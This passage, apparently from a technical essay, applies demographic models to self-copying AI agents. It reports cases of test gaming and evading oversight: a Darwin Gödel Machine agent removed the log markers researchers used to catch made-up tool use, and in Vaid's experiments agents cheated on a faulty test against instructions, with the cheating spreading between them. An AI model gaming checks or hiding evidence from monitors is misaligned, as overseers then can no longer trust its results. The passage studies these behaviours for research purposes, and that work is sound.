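Natural selection can correct the population, because it depends on how many offspring each line leaves. The line that kept the right behaviour slowly outgrows the other, at a rate set by the remaining difference between them. If the right value of f is 0.6 and the evaluator's target is 0.55, the formula gives a correction rate of about 0.01 per generation, roughly 80 times slower than the agent-directed rate in the table. Smaller evaluator errors last longer. If no line has kept the right behaviour, selection cannot correct the error in this model.

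Lo and Zhao give a real example of a flawed evaluator, in which a descendant agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine earned a perfect score by removing the log markers that researchers used to detect made-up tool use. The theorem makes simple assumptions, including a fixed target, but the details don't affect its main point, that faster adaptation per generation helps only if the evaluator is right.

### Behaviour that spreads between running agents

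Agents can also change without producing new agents, by copying each other's behaviour. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether cheating spreads this way, in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents from six commercial models. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade agents to get around the tests and told them to report a task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it wrote code designed to pass the faulty test anyway.

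Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat listed as accepted, compared with 4% of agents whose record held only honest work. Rejecting the cheat gave limited protection. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated.

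Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. In each network, Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round. Where honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters on the first problem rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2%. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so exposure does not always make cheating spread.

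The model also mattered. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat, so the results provide little evidence of how often cheating would start in ordinary use.

The agents in these experiments had fixed weights and made no copies of themselves. Cheating spread among agents that were already running, so the process has no generation time. A simple model makes it comparable with selection. Suppose agents meet at random, and a behaviour passes from those who have it to those who don't at a rate c per day. If p is the share of agents with the behaviour, then

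dp/dt = (c + Δr) p (1 − p)

where Δr is the growth-rate advantage of agents with the behaviour, and copies inherit it. The contact rate adds directly to the growth-rate advantage. With no copying at all, the behaviour goes from 1% to 99% of agents in 9.19/c days. A behaviour that lowers its carriers' growth rate by 0.1 per day can still spread if c is above 0.1.

In Vaid's silent networks, the log odds of cheating rose by about 0.41 per round. If a round lasted a day, cheaters would need a growth-rate advantage of 0.41 per day for selection alone to match this rise. The comparison is rough because each agent saw only six others and some agents were planted.

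Whether a copy inherits such a behaviour depends on what the parent passes on. Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty record. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted on the first problem cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. A copy that receives the whole conversation would probably keep the habit, and one that receives only a summary might mostly lose it. If copies never inherit the behaviour, copying lowers the share of agents that have it, and it spreads from a small share only if c + Δr exceeds the carriers' copying rate.

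### When age no longer predicts copying

The formulas for T, T_R and T_C used so far treat copying as a function of age. But agents that change while they run may copy themselves faster because of what they have learned or how much compute they have acquired, so two agents of the same age can copy at very different rates. Demographers met this problem with plants and fish, whose size often matters more than their age, and the class-based models described earlier deal with it.

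Suppose novice agents copy themselves once every two days on average, become skilled at a rate of 0.1 per day, and then copy themselves twice a day. No agent stops. The table shows what happens when none, half or all of a skilled agent's copies start out skilled.

| Skilled agents' copies that start out skilled | Growth rate (per day) | Share of agents that are skilled | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 13% | 1.80 days |
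| Half | 1.14 | 42% | 0.96 days |
| All | 2.00 | nearly all | 0.50 days |

In the first row, age alone is enough to calculate T. All agents start as novices, so an average agent of age x copies at the rate 2 − 1.5e^(−0.1x), and the age-based formula gives the same T of 1.80 days. In the other rows, two new agents may have quite different prospects from the start. Recording copying by age in a batch of novices and putting the results into the Euler–Lotka equation would predict growth of 0.69 per day, but the true rate in these rows is 1.14 or 2.

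State-based models give T directly. Bienvenu and Legendre's formula works for any set of classes, including novice and skilled. Giaimo and Traulsen note that when new copies differ, the mean age of parents matches this T only if each copy is weighted by its reproductive value. In the middle row, a skilled agent has 7.4 times the reproductive value of a novice. The weighted mean is 0.96 days and the unweighted mean is 0.93 days. They are close because skilled and novice parents are of similar ages.

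Lotka showed that R0 and the average timing of reproduction together determine the growth rate, but only for populations sorted by age. *Generation time, net reproductive rate, and growth in stage-age structured populations* (Steiner, Tuljapurkar and Coulson, 2014) extends this lifetime approach to populations sorted by both stage and age. It defines a new measure of timing that, together with R0, approximates the growth rate, and uses it to examine how growth depends on changes in individuals' traits, on selection, and on the resemblance between parents and offspring. *Age × stage‐classified demographic analysis* also favours a lifetime measure, the cohort parent age, as the time scale of a life history.

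R0 and the cohort parent age are infinite for every row of the table, as they were for the immortal agents discussed earlier. A shutdown rate of 0.1 per day makes both finite, but dividing ln R0 by the cohort parent age still underestimates fast growth. In the first row, R0 becomes 12.5 and the cohort parent age 13 days, so the estimate is 0.19 per day, while the true growth rate is 0.59 per day.
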